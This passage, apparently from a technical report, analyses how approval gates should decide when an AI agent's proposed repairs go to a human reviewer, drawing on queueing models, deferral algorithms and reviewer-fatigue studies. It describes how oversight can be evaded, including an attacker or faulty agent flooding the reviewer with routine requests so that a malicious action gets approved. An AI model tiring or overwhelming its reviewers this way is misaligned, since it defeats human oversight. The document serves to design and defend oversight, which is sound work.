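Restarting the internal database has eight times the expected loss of flushing the payment cache, even though a minute of payment downtime costs 50 times as much. Review is worth the wait for both restarts but not for either cache flush. Criticality doesn't change any of these four decisions, because it multiplies both the cost of waiting and the cost of a bad repair. Criticality matters when the engineer has time for only one review. The payment restart should then go first, because reviewing it saves $55,000 after the cost of waiting, compared with $1,100 for the internal restart.

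This changes if a bad repair can spread to a more important service. If the payment service has a fail-close dependency on the internal database, a minute of outage costs $5,100 instead of $100. The expected loss from the internal restart rises from $2,400 to $122,400, while the cost of waiting stays at $100. An error in the dependency map can therefore matter more than an error in any of the numbers.

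Teams without revenue figures can assign relative penalties to mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built an approval gate for coding agents that counts 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 50 for running one that it should have blocked. If an action can only be safe or in the worst class, these penalties justify asking whenever the probability of the worst class is above 2%. On Turan's deliberately difficult test set, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio and notes that a less extreme one would shift the result towards escalating less.

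The cost per minute of downtime doesn't capture every kind of harm. Google compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google would consider it right to take the whole service down as part of the remedy for the second problem. A fixed rule should therefore send any action that could expose or delete private data to a person, whatever the expected loss from downtime.

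### How far reviewers agree on risk

Many of these ratings depend on someone's judgment of what is risky. Turan tested how consistent such judgments are by having three reviewers label 125 proposed agent actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. However, the reviewers were language models rather than people, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. Their overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71 on the equivalent measure for pairs. The pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47) and labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious reviewer.

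Turan gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk and chose mostly hard cases, so the setup itself produced some of this disagreement. The 0.52 shows that attitude alone can change the label on many borderline actions, but it doesn't measure how often real engineers would disagree.

Reported agreement among human raters varies widely. In *Farsight* (2024), seven people rated possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm. Average agreement between pairs was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a similar chance-corrected scale. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human raters gave the same score for the risk of an agent's actions 91.5% of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for chance. Two raters who each called 95% of actions harmless at random would agree about 90% of the time.

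*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, suggests a way to get more consistent ratings. Eight people practised on two examples, then each answered 21 narrower questions about a threat, and the researchers calculated its severity from the answers. The result matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This figure isn't corrected for chance either, and threats to a protocol may be easier to rate than repairs during an incident, but a team can try the same method with little effort. Two engineers could separately record which services each type of repair touches, how long its last rollback took and whether it can lose data, and the gate could calculate the ratings from their answers. The team can resolve differences between these answers by checking the system's records or testing the rollback, which wouldn't be possible if the engineers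 disagreed over whether a repair feels risky.

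## Setting a threshold that moves with the review queue

Once proposed actions are ranked by risk, a gate needs a threshold for escalating them to the engineer. That threshold should depend on how many reviews the engineer can finish, which changes from hour to hour. An adaptive gate therefore needs a way to measure load and a rule for setting the threshold from that measurement.

### Measuring load

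The easiest measure is the number of reviews already waiting, which the gate can count exactly. But the wait also depends on how much time the engineer has for reviews. In the invented shift, a review takes 10 minutes and the engineer has half of each hour for reviews, so a new request behind three others gets its decision after about 80 minutes. If an incident leaves only a tenth of each hour for reviews, the same request gets its decision after 400 minutes.

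The gate therefore also needs an estimate of how many minutes the engineer has free for reviews. The number of open incidents is a good indicator, since two can fill a shift. Recent pages give an earlier warning because they arrive before anyone has worked out what is wrong, but the gate should group them by cause before counting them. Neither measure covers meetings or handovers, and often only the engineer knows how much time is left. A team can estimate it from incidents and pages and let the engineer correct the estimate.

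These measures combine into an expected wait:

`expected wait = (reviews waiting + 1) × minutes per review / share of time free`

*Customer Service Operations* (2026) mathematically models when a chatbot or a front-line employee should pass a customer to an expert. In this model, too, the best policy depends on both incoming traffic and the experts' availability.

When an engineer approves requests without reading them, the queue clears in seconds. The gate then sends that engineer more requests, because queue-based measures count a short queue as spare capacity. The "minutes per review" in the formula should therefore be the time a careful review takes, rather than the time recent approvals took.

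### How waiting grows with the escalation rate

Suppose requests arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around their average. With one reviewer, the average time from request to decision is then:

`time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)`

In the hypothetical shift, the agent proposes 10 actions an hour and the engineer can review 3. If the gate escalates 15% of actions, the engineer receives 1.5 requests an hour, and each takes an average of 1/(3 − 1.5) hours, or 40 minutes, including the wait. At 25%, the average rises to 2 hours. At 40%, the engineer receives 4 requests an hour, so the queue grows by one every hour.

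The queue doesn't settle at 30% either, although arrivals then match capacity on average. Random arrivals leave the engineer idle at some moments and overloaded at others, and the idle time can't be used later to clear the backlog. A gate set to use all 36 reviews in a shift will therefore produce long waits.

The 2-hour figure is a long-run average, and a queue that starts the shift empty would still be somewhat below it when the shift ends. The figure also depends on how much review times vary, and if every review took equally long, the average at 25% would be 70 minutes. Even the 40-minute average for a reviewer who is busy only half of the available time is three times the downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows in a quarter. That is too slow for an outage on such a service, unless urgent requests can go first.

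*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, gives the version of this formula for several reviewers. It also notes that whoever writes the escalation rule determines the arrival rate. Before switching a gate on, a team can therefore calculate whether its engineers could keep up.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how a threshold should change with the queue. In their model, time passes in rounds. At most one question arrives per round, a language model answers it, and the system either returns the answer or sends the question to an expert. For an approval gate, the answer corresponds to a proposed repair. The gate should escalate if:

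`c_e × (1 − h) > M(b)`

The left side is the expected cost of an unreviewed error, where c_e is the cost of a wrong action and h is the probability that the automation is right. On the right, M(b) is the marginal cost of a review when b are already in the queue. It includes a fixed cost per review, c_exp, and a cost, c_hold, for every round a request waits.

M(b) is easiest to calculate for the last decision, when there are no later requests to delay. Let μ be the probability that one review finishes in a round. The first review in the queue then takes 1/μ rounds on average, the second 2/μ, and so on, so clearing b reviews costs c_hold × b(b + 1)/(2μ). Adding a review raises this cost by c_hold × (b + 1)/μ if no review finishes in the current round, and by c_hold × b/μ if one does. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, 1 − μ and μ, and adding the fixed cost gives:

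`M(b) = c_exp + c_hold × [(b + 1)/μ − 1]`

This example uses c_e = 100, c_exp = 5, c_hold = 1 and μ = 0.5. If a round lasts 10 minutes, this μ matches the invented shift's 3 reviews an hour. With an empty queue, M(0) = 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the gate escalates any action with more than a 6% chance of being wrong. The table shows the accuracy below which the gate escalates, first with these costs and then for a service where a wrong action costs ten times as much.

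| Reviews in the queue | Wrong action costs 100 | Wrong action costs 1,000 | Wrong action costs 1,000, and its own delay costs 10 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 86% | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| 9 | 76% | 97.6% | 80.5% |

The average action in the invented shift has a 5% chance of being harmful. With the costs in the first column, it would run without review even if the engineer were idle.

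In the second column, criticality outweighs load, so the critical service's threshold is higher with nine reviews waiting than the ordinary service's is with none. The critical service's threshold would fall to 94% only with 27 reviews waiting.

But a fault on a critical service usually also costs more while it waits for repair. The third column includes this cost, which removes most of the extra protection when the queue is long. The earlier dollar figures for two database restarts show this more clearly. Reviewing the payment restart saves $60,000, and each place in the queue adds 20 minutes of delay at $500 a minute. Reviewing the internal restart saves $1,200, and delay costs $10 a minute. Both reviews stop being worth the wait once five others are ahead of them, even though one service is 50 times as critical as the other.

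The order of the queue can matter as much as the threshold, because letting critical requests go first restores much of the protection. With nine ordinary reviews waiting, a critical request at the front of the queue adds a cost of 10 for its own delay and 18 for delaying the others by two rounds each. With the fixed cost of 5, the total is 33, so the threshold is 96.7% instead of 80.5%.

Before the last round, M(b) is at least the value the formula gives, because a new review may also delay requests that haven't arrived yet. The thresholds in the first three columns are therefore upper limits. Saketos and colleagues prove that their rule's threshold is never higher than the one for an empty queue in the last round.

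### Learning how often the agent is right

The rule needs h, which a team doesn't know when it installs an agent. The agent's own confidence can be a poor substitute. Saketos and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer each question in a set of medical exams 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 79% of the time.

Reviews show how often the agent is right, but only for the cases that the gate escalates. Because of this selective feedback, a gate that relies on simple averages can get stuck with a wrong estimate. If the first few reviews of a type of repair happen to go well, the gate stops escalating that type and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

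The learning algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids the trap by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. It groups cases by the automation's confidence and counts how many reviewed answers in each group were right. It then applies the escalation rule using the lowest accuracy that is statistically compatible with those results. The estimate for a group with no reviews is 0%, so the gate escalates its cases unless the queue is too long to justify it. As correct answers accumulate, the estimate rises until it passes the threshold and the gate lets that group's cases proceed without review.

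The estimate is the lowest q for which `N × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T`. N is the number of completed reviews in the group, ĥ is the share that were right, and T is the total number of rounds. The function kl measures how badly a true accuracy of q would explain the observed share. With T = 100,000 and every answer correct, the estimate is 50% after 20 reviews, 87% after 100 and 94% after 226.

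An engineer who does 36 reviews a shift would need more than six shifts to complete 226 reviews of one group, even if they reviewed nothing else. Meeting the critical service's 99.4% threshold would take about 2,320 reviews, or 64 shifts. Rare repairs to critical services would almost never qualify to run unreviewed, but many teams would want to review them anyway.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance as regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy that knows every h from the start. They prove that when each group's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, KL-PBD's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

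The main experiments use three sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exams (MedMCQA). Expert review is simulated by revealing the known correct answer. One question arrives every round, a review finishes with probability 0.35, and the queue holds at most 8. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the table's figures can be read as the number of additional wrong answers per 100,000 questions that would add the same penalty. The figures are averages over 100 runs with Qwen3-4B.

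| Gate | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed confidence threshold | 756 | 542 | 5,307 |
| Threshold moves with the queue, trusts the model's confidence | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Moves with the queue, learns from simple averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |

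The first two rows come closest to comparing a fixed gate with an adaptive one, since both gates rely on the model's confidence. The adaptive gate did better on all three sets, and with two weaker models. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive gate, because the researchers tuned the fixed threshold as if every level of confidence were equally common, while the adaptive gate learned the real frequencies.

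The third and last rows are a cleaner test because the two gates differ only in whether they account for the queue. The penalty for ignoring the queue was small on school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert, but over 100 times as large on the medical questions. When the researchers varied review speed on the medical questions, the two gates performed identically if every review finished before the next question. When the probability of finishing by then was 0.2, the gate that ignored the queue had more than 200 times the regret of the other. Adapting to load therefore helps a team only if its reviewers fall behind.

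Caution can also hurt performance. On competition mathematics, where the model's confidence was a reasonable guide, plain KL-PBD did worse than the gate that took that confidence at face value. The gate that learned from simple averages was erratic. With one of the weaker models, its regret on competition mathematics ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was generally highest in the runs that escalated least.

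### Choosing which requests wait and which go first

Social media companies faced the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to remove posts that a model scores as very harmful, keep those with low scores and send the rest to people.

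Their alternative, called BACID, sends a post to review if:

`β × r × ℓ ≥ Q`

Here r is the harm expected per period if the automated decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods during which people will see the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queueing the platform accepts. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID assigns them the oldest post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed. For repairs, r × ℓ corresponds to the expected loss from running the action without review.

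In the paper's main simulation, one type of post is usually harmless and the other is borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the recommended β, a usually harmless post joins the queue only if at most one of its type is waiting, while a borderline post joins if at most five of its type are. The rule therefore firmly limits the queue while giving more places to posts for which review is more useful.

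The simulation ran for 500,000 periods. Staffing alternated between 9 reviewers for 4,000 periods and 2 reviewers for 1,000. An average of 0.6 posts arrived per period, while the team could handle 0.45 with 9 reviewers and 0.1 with 2. BACID's loss stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark in which admitted posts never wait. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that reviewed everything and one that reviewed nothing.

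The most informative of the five was given the exact arrival rates and staffing levels for every period, much as a team knows its rota, but not the current queue. It still did much worse than BACID, partly because its plan used all of the reviewers' capacity. That makes waits grow without limit, as a 30% escalation rate does in the invented shift. A plan with some slack would probably have come closer.

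Lykouris and Weng also found that a gate can fail to learn. In another simulation, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but the system didn't know this at the start. A second type always had a longer queue, so reviewers never saw any posts of the first type, and the system left them all up. They fixed this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the system knows too little about, and reviewing that post first. An operations team could need the same fix if requests from a busy payment service are always reviewed before a rare repair to a minor service, although random audits can also supply the missing evidence.

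### Dividing requests among several reviewers

The rules so far treat reviewers as interchangeable, but a primary and a secondary engineer may know different services and have different amounts of time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, an early method for this situation developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

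DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that transaction correctly. It is trained on past cases, each of which needs a decision from only one analyst. An optimiser then divides the whole batch of cases among the classifier and the analysts to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving anyone more cases than their limit allows.

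Assigning reviews as a batch can produce fewer errors than giving each one to the best available reviewer in turn. In an invented example, the primary engineer would judge a database repair correctly 95% of the time and a network repair 90% of the time, while the secondary would be correct 94% and 60% of the time. Each has time for one review. Giving the database repair to the primary, who is slightly better at judging it, leaves the network repair to the secondary and produces 0.45 errors on average. Swapping the assignments reduces this to 0.16.

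A manager can change the limits at any time without retraining the models, so the method can handle days off and changing shifts. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on every case, including those it will probably pass to a person. They argue that a classifier trained to specialise in the cases it keeps would be weakest on the ones it has to take over when an analyst is absent. The same argument applies to a remediation agent whose reviewer is busy with an incident.

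In tests on fraud-detection scenarios with teams of 9 analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The researchers used synthetic analysts because large public datasets with decisions from several people are scarce. The size of the gain therefore depends on how realistically they modelled differences between analysts.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) presents a method that learns each reviewer's strengths during operation. It assigns each case to the reviewer with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty, which rises when that reviewer has had more than their target share of cases. The targets are long-run shares, such as 10% of all cases, so the method balances work over weeks but doesn't adjust when someone is overwhelmed tonight.

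### What happens when the assumptions fail

Saketos and colleagues, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers catch only a share of harmful actions, the expected benefit of a review shrinks by the same proportion. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a wrong action that costs 100 justifies spending at most 13.6 on a review. With an empty queue, the gate should then escalate only actions with more than a 44% chance of being wrong. With four or more reviews waiting, it should escalate nothing, because M(4) is 14, which already exceeds 13.6. If the catch rate falls as reviewers tire, the gate should escalate even less. A team that doesn't measure its catch rate could therefore optimise its gate and still run reviews that cost more than they save.

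The models also assume the costs are known. In a simulation by Saketos and colleagues, where a wrong answer costs 2, raising the cost of waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 per round reduced the escalation rate from 50% to 23% and the share of correct answers from 91% to 81%. The algorithm aimed to minimize cost in both cases, so whoever sets the cost of waiting also decides how much human oversight there is. A team can check its costs by converting them into a table of thresholds like the one above and asking whether its engineers would accept those thresholds.

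Steady arrivals are the least realistic assumption for on-call work. At a 15% escalation rate, the invented shift produces 18 requests, with an average time of 40 minutes each. If all 18 arrive during a two-hour incident, the average wait is about 2 hours and the last request waits 4, even if the engineer keeps reviewing at the normal pace. Requests can also lead to more requests. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that combine people and agents, escalations become more frequent as technical debt builds up. This is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement, but it resembles Google's example of a hypothetical team whose unfixed root causes keep setting off new pages.

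An incident can also make errors and delays more harmful while it takes up the engineer's time. Suppose it reduces μ from 0.5 to 0.1 and four reviews are waiting. M(4) rises to 54, so for an ordinary service, the gate escalates only actions that are more likely than not to be wrong. If the incident also raises the cost of a wrong action from 100 to 1,000, the threshold returns to 94.6%, almost the same as when the engineer was idle. But if the cost of delay also rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 50.5%. Whether the gate should request more or fewer approvals during an incident therefore depends on whether a wrong repair or a late one does more damage, so a data-corruption fault may call for more approvals and a simple overload for fewer.

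Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a similar conflict, in which the automation becomes temporarily less reliable. They prove that the gate should escalate less as the queue grows. They also prove that it should escalate more when reliability drops, if the added risk outweighs the expected congestion. A gate that tracks only the queue would not adjust for the drop in reliability.

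Their simulation is less convincing. They report average costs of 58.37 for a fixed threshold, 27.00 for one that follows the queue, and 26.05 for one that also follows reliability. But their fixed threshold hardly used the reviewers, with an average of 0.22 tasks in the queue, and 41% of its decisions counted as severe errors. With their stated costs and a capacity of 6 tasks a minute (5 reviewers at 1.2 each, although the paper gives the total as 7.5), a fixed threshold that escalated the riskiest 42% of tasks would cost about 23, less than either adaptive threshold. Most of the reported saving therefore probably comes from a badly chosen fixed threshold.

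More usefully, they prove that adjusting the threshold can't make up for a lack of reviewers. A team first decides which actions are too risky to run without review. If those actions arrive faster on average than people can review them, every threshold either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow forever. In the incident above, the engineer can finish only 0.6 reviews an hour. If 10% of the agent's 10 hourly proposals are harmful and each would cost 1,000, the rule keeps escalating typical proposals until nine are waiting, and the last of them waits 15 hours. After that, typical proposals run without review. A team in this position needs another reviewer or an agent that proposes fewer risky repairs.

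## Allowing for reviewers who tire

The queue rule charges each review for the delay it causes, but it assumes that an engineer reads the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. If scrutiny falls with each request, the value of a review depends on when it comes. Let L be the expected loss if an action runs unseen, and c(ℓ) the catch rate on the ℓth review of the shift. Then:

`benefit of escalating = L × c(ℓ)`

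When waiting for review costs $500, an action with an expected loss of $1,000 is worth escalating if reviewers catch 90% of bad actions, but not if they catch 30%.

Each review also leaves the engineer less attentive for later ones. Suppose each review lowers the catch rate of every later review by 2 percentage points, and the engineer will do 10 more, each on an action with an expected loss of $2,000. An extra review now adds 10 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $400 to the expected losses from those later actions. At a current catch rate of 80%, the extra review is worthwhile only if the action's own expected loss is above $400 / 0.8 = $500, even if the delay costs nothing. The last review of a shift has no such cost. There is therefore reason for a gate to be selective early in the shift, to save attention for later reviews, and also late in the shift, because the engineer has little attention left.

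### Turan's simulated reviewer

Turan simulated a reviewer like this, using the same 125 proposed coding actions as in the test of agreement on risk. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is:

`r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))`

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 50% at the fiftieth review and reaches the floor at the sixty-fifth. A dangerous action gets through if the gate lets it run without review or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the gate's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

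| Reviews before scrutiny falls (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, asking about every action is worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan says this follows from the assumed curve and isn't a finding about real people.

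Extra reviews can do harm because safe actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later in the list. The curve alone doesn't make extra reviews harmful, since even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. If all 125 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with C = 25 would stop about 49 of the first 65 and 61 of the full 125. Turan counts 83 of the actions as dangerous and 42 as safe. In a related test, Turan's preferred threshold escalated 26% of safe actions. If the 64% setting uses the same threshold, the reviewer sees 69 dangerous actions and 11 safe ones, and stops about 48 of the dangerous ones. Escalating everything adds 14 dangerous actions and 31 safe ones, and the number of dangerous actions stopped falls to about 36.

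The order of the requests matters too. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the same assumption would give about 46% and 52% instead of 42% and 57%. So most of the 15-point gap probably comes from where those actions happen to appear in the test set.

Adding a second reviewer helps more than any tuning of the threshold in Turan's simulation does for a single reviewer with C = 25. If two reviewers with C = 25 split all 125 requests and the dangerous ones were spread evenly, about 23% of the dangerous requests would get through, compared with 52% for one reviewer.

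Turan also tested an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 of them gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 110 routine actions for a 10% chance, but 250 still raised the chance to its maximum of about 80%. A faulty remediation agent could tire the engineer in the same way by proposing one routine restart after another.

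The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even before they tire, so more dangerous actions would get through than the table shows.

### FALCON, a gate that counts earlier reviews

Turan's gate uses one threshold for the whole session. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead train a gate that takes the reviewer's past work into account in each decision. Their system, FALCON, chooses whether a classifier or a person labels each image in a stream.

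The person's accuracy, w, first rises and then falls with ρ, the number of images they have already labelled:

`warm-up: w(ρ) = w_0 + (w_peak − w_0) × (ρ / (p × L))²`

`decline: w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k × (ρ − d × L)))`

Here L is the number of images in the session. Accuracy starts at w_0, peaks after p × L images and falls fastest around d × L, and k sets how sharply it falls. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and eventually falls to 70%, with p = 0.05, d = 0.375 and k = 0.1. In a session of 200 images, this person's accuracy peaks after 10 images, is still 98% after 50, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

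FALCON takes as input the current image and the count ρ, which goes up by one whenever the person labels an image. It learns by trial and error, earning a point for each correct label. Because each image given to the person changes their accuracy on later ones, FALCON can learn to reserve the person for images the classifier would probably get wrong. Each training session uses a randomly chosen fatigue curve, so FALCON doesn't need the curve of the person it will work with.

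The training also sets upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work, with a penalty that grows for as long as the share is outside them. A range of 55% to 65%, for example, leaves the classifier with about 40% of the images. A lower limit would also help protect an approval gate from selective feedback.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods that assume constant human accuracy. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy over every possible division of work, from the person labelling everything to the classifier labelling everything.

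| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar100) | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Microscope images of mouse bone (MiceBone) | 84.6 | 86.1 |

The gains are modest and depend on how quickly people tire. On the everyday objects, when all the methods had trained on the same type of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

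All the people in these tests are simulated, and they tire according to the same formula that FALCON trained on. Their errors depend only on how many images they have labelled, so an image's difficulty affects neither their accuracy nor how much they tire. A harmful repair that looks routine would be harder for a real engineer to catch than an obviously destructive command.

In one test, the simulated reviewer tires along a curve from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat the other methods. The curve makes the fatigue more realistic, but this is the closest the paper comes to testing with real people.

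### Whether experts tire this way

A much larger study of mammogram readers found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The share of women in whom the experts found cancer didn't fall over 200 consecutive cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The drop was mostly among women without cancer, so overall accuracy improved.

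Easier cases at the end of a session can't explain this. In one arm of the trial behind the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became less willing to recall women with minimal signs of cancer. The same shift may do more harm elsewhere. The researchers cite a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by about 5%.

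Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that laboratory studies may exaggerate fatigue because participants know that a miss won't hurt anyone. The same could be true of Anthropic's testers. But the mammogram readers were specialists with no incident to handle at the same time, and they chose their own pace and breaks, whereas an on-call engineer has little control over when requests arrive.

The English results also show that a falling rejection rate late in a shift doesn't prove fatigue, since the engineer may just have stopped rejecting harmless repairs.

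Fatigue may also depend on how many requests a reviewer sees at once and how many of them are repeats. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to about 1.27 million on-screen reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The total number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to six new reminders in the months after they were introduced.

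The clinicians may also have had different kinds of patients, so these differences between them don't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Still, they suggest counting the requests in each incident as well as the total for the shift. If an agent proposes the same restart four times, the reviewer should get one request noting the repeats, rather than four requests.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity

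Hospitals have tried to reduce this kind of overload for years. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. As with an approval prompt, one click lets a possibly harmful action proceed. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that prescribers overrode about 80% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Many overrides are justified, but estimates of the unjustified share range from 3% to over 90%.

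A common remedy is to sort alerts into tiers by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

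The 100% compliance is weak evidence about attention, because the hospital with tiers used hard stops for its most severe alerts. Compliance with moderate alerts, 29% with tiers against 10% without, is more informative. But hospitals differ in many ways besides their software, and Paterno and colleagues didn't randomise which one had tiers. A hard stop resembles AWS's rule that its agent can't delete resources even if an engineer approves. It doesn't rely on anyone's alertness, so it suits actions that should never run.

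Removing the less important alerts should show more directly whether people pay more attention to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) studied a Baltimore hospital that switched off its intermediate alerts and kept the severe ones. It compared about 242,000 medication orders from the five months before the change with 246,000 from the five months after. The share of orders that produced an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and prescribers cancelled 7.4% of the orders that produced an alert, up from 5.3%.

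Among orders with a single alert, prescribers accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). This rise doesn't show that they read more carefully. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same increase.

Alerts that the hospital left unchanged provide a better test. Knight and colleagues had hoped that prescribers would pay more attention to these as well, but acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The mix of orders with a single alert had also changed, however. An operations team could misread its own results in the same way. If a gate stops sending low-risk repairs to engineers, its rejection rate will rise even if they read as carefully as before, so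 the team should compare catch rates on the same kinds of planted proposals before and after the change.

A severity label also loses its value if most alerts that carry it are false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that the prescribers were usually right. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts. A team with too many approval requests should check whether one common repair causes many of them, since correcting its risk rating might remove more requests than any adjustment for fatigue.

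Changing who receives the alert may help more. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed several designs and concluded that sending different alerts to prescribers and pharmacists reduced fatigue most. For repairs, this would mean sending each request to an engineer who knows that part of the system, much as DeCCaF matches transactions to fraud analysts.

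Evidence that any of this protects patients is mixed. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, found moderate evidence linking improved or targeted medication alerts to fewer errors and less harm from drugs. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight suitable studies in a search up to the end of 2024, and describes the effect on patients as unproven. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. An approval gate can likewise improve its acceptance figures without preventing any outages.

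The tiers in these hospitals also stay the same however busy the staff are. They sort by risk, so their results can support choosing requests by severity but not changing the threshold with load.

### Automation that responds to the operator's load

Researchers in aviation and robotics have tested systems that respond to load. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) distinguishes adaptable automation, which the operator turns up or down, from adaptive automation, which adjusts itself. The argument for adaptive automation is that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they judge their own performance and workload. A gate that lets engineers correct its estimate of their free time should therefore also keep using its own counts of pages and incidents.

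Simultaneous events seem particularly demanding. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people supervised several autonomous drones that explained their actions. Median perceived workload was 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two where several events happened at once and at least one drone responded incorrectly. The effect of the simultaneous events can't be separated from that of the errors, but an on-call engineer often faces both together.

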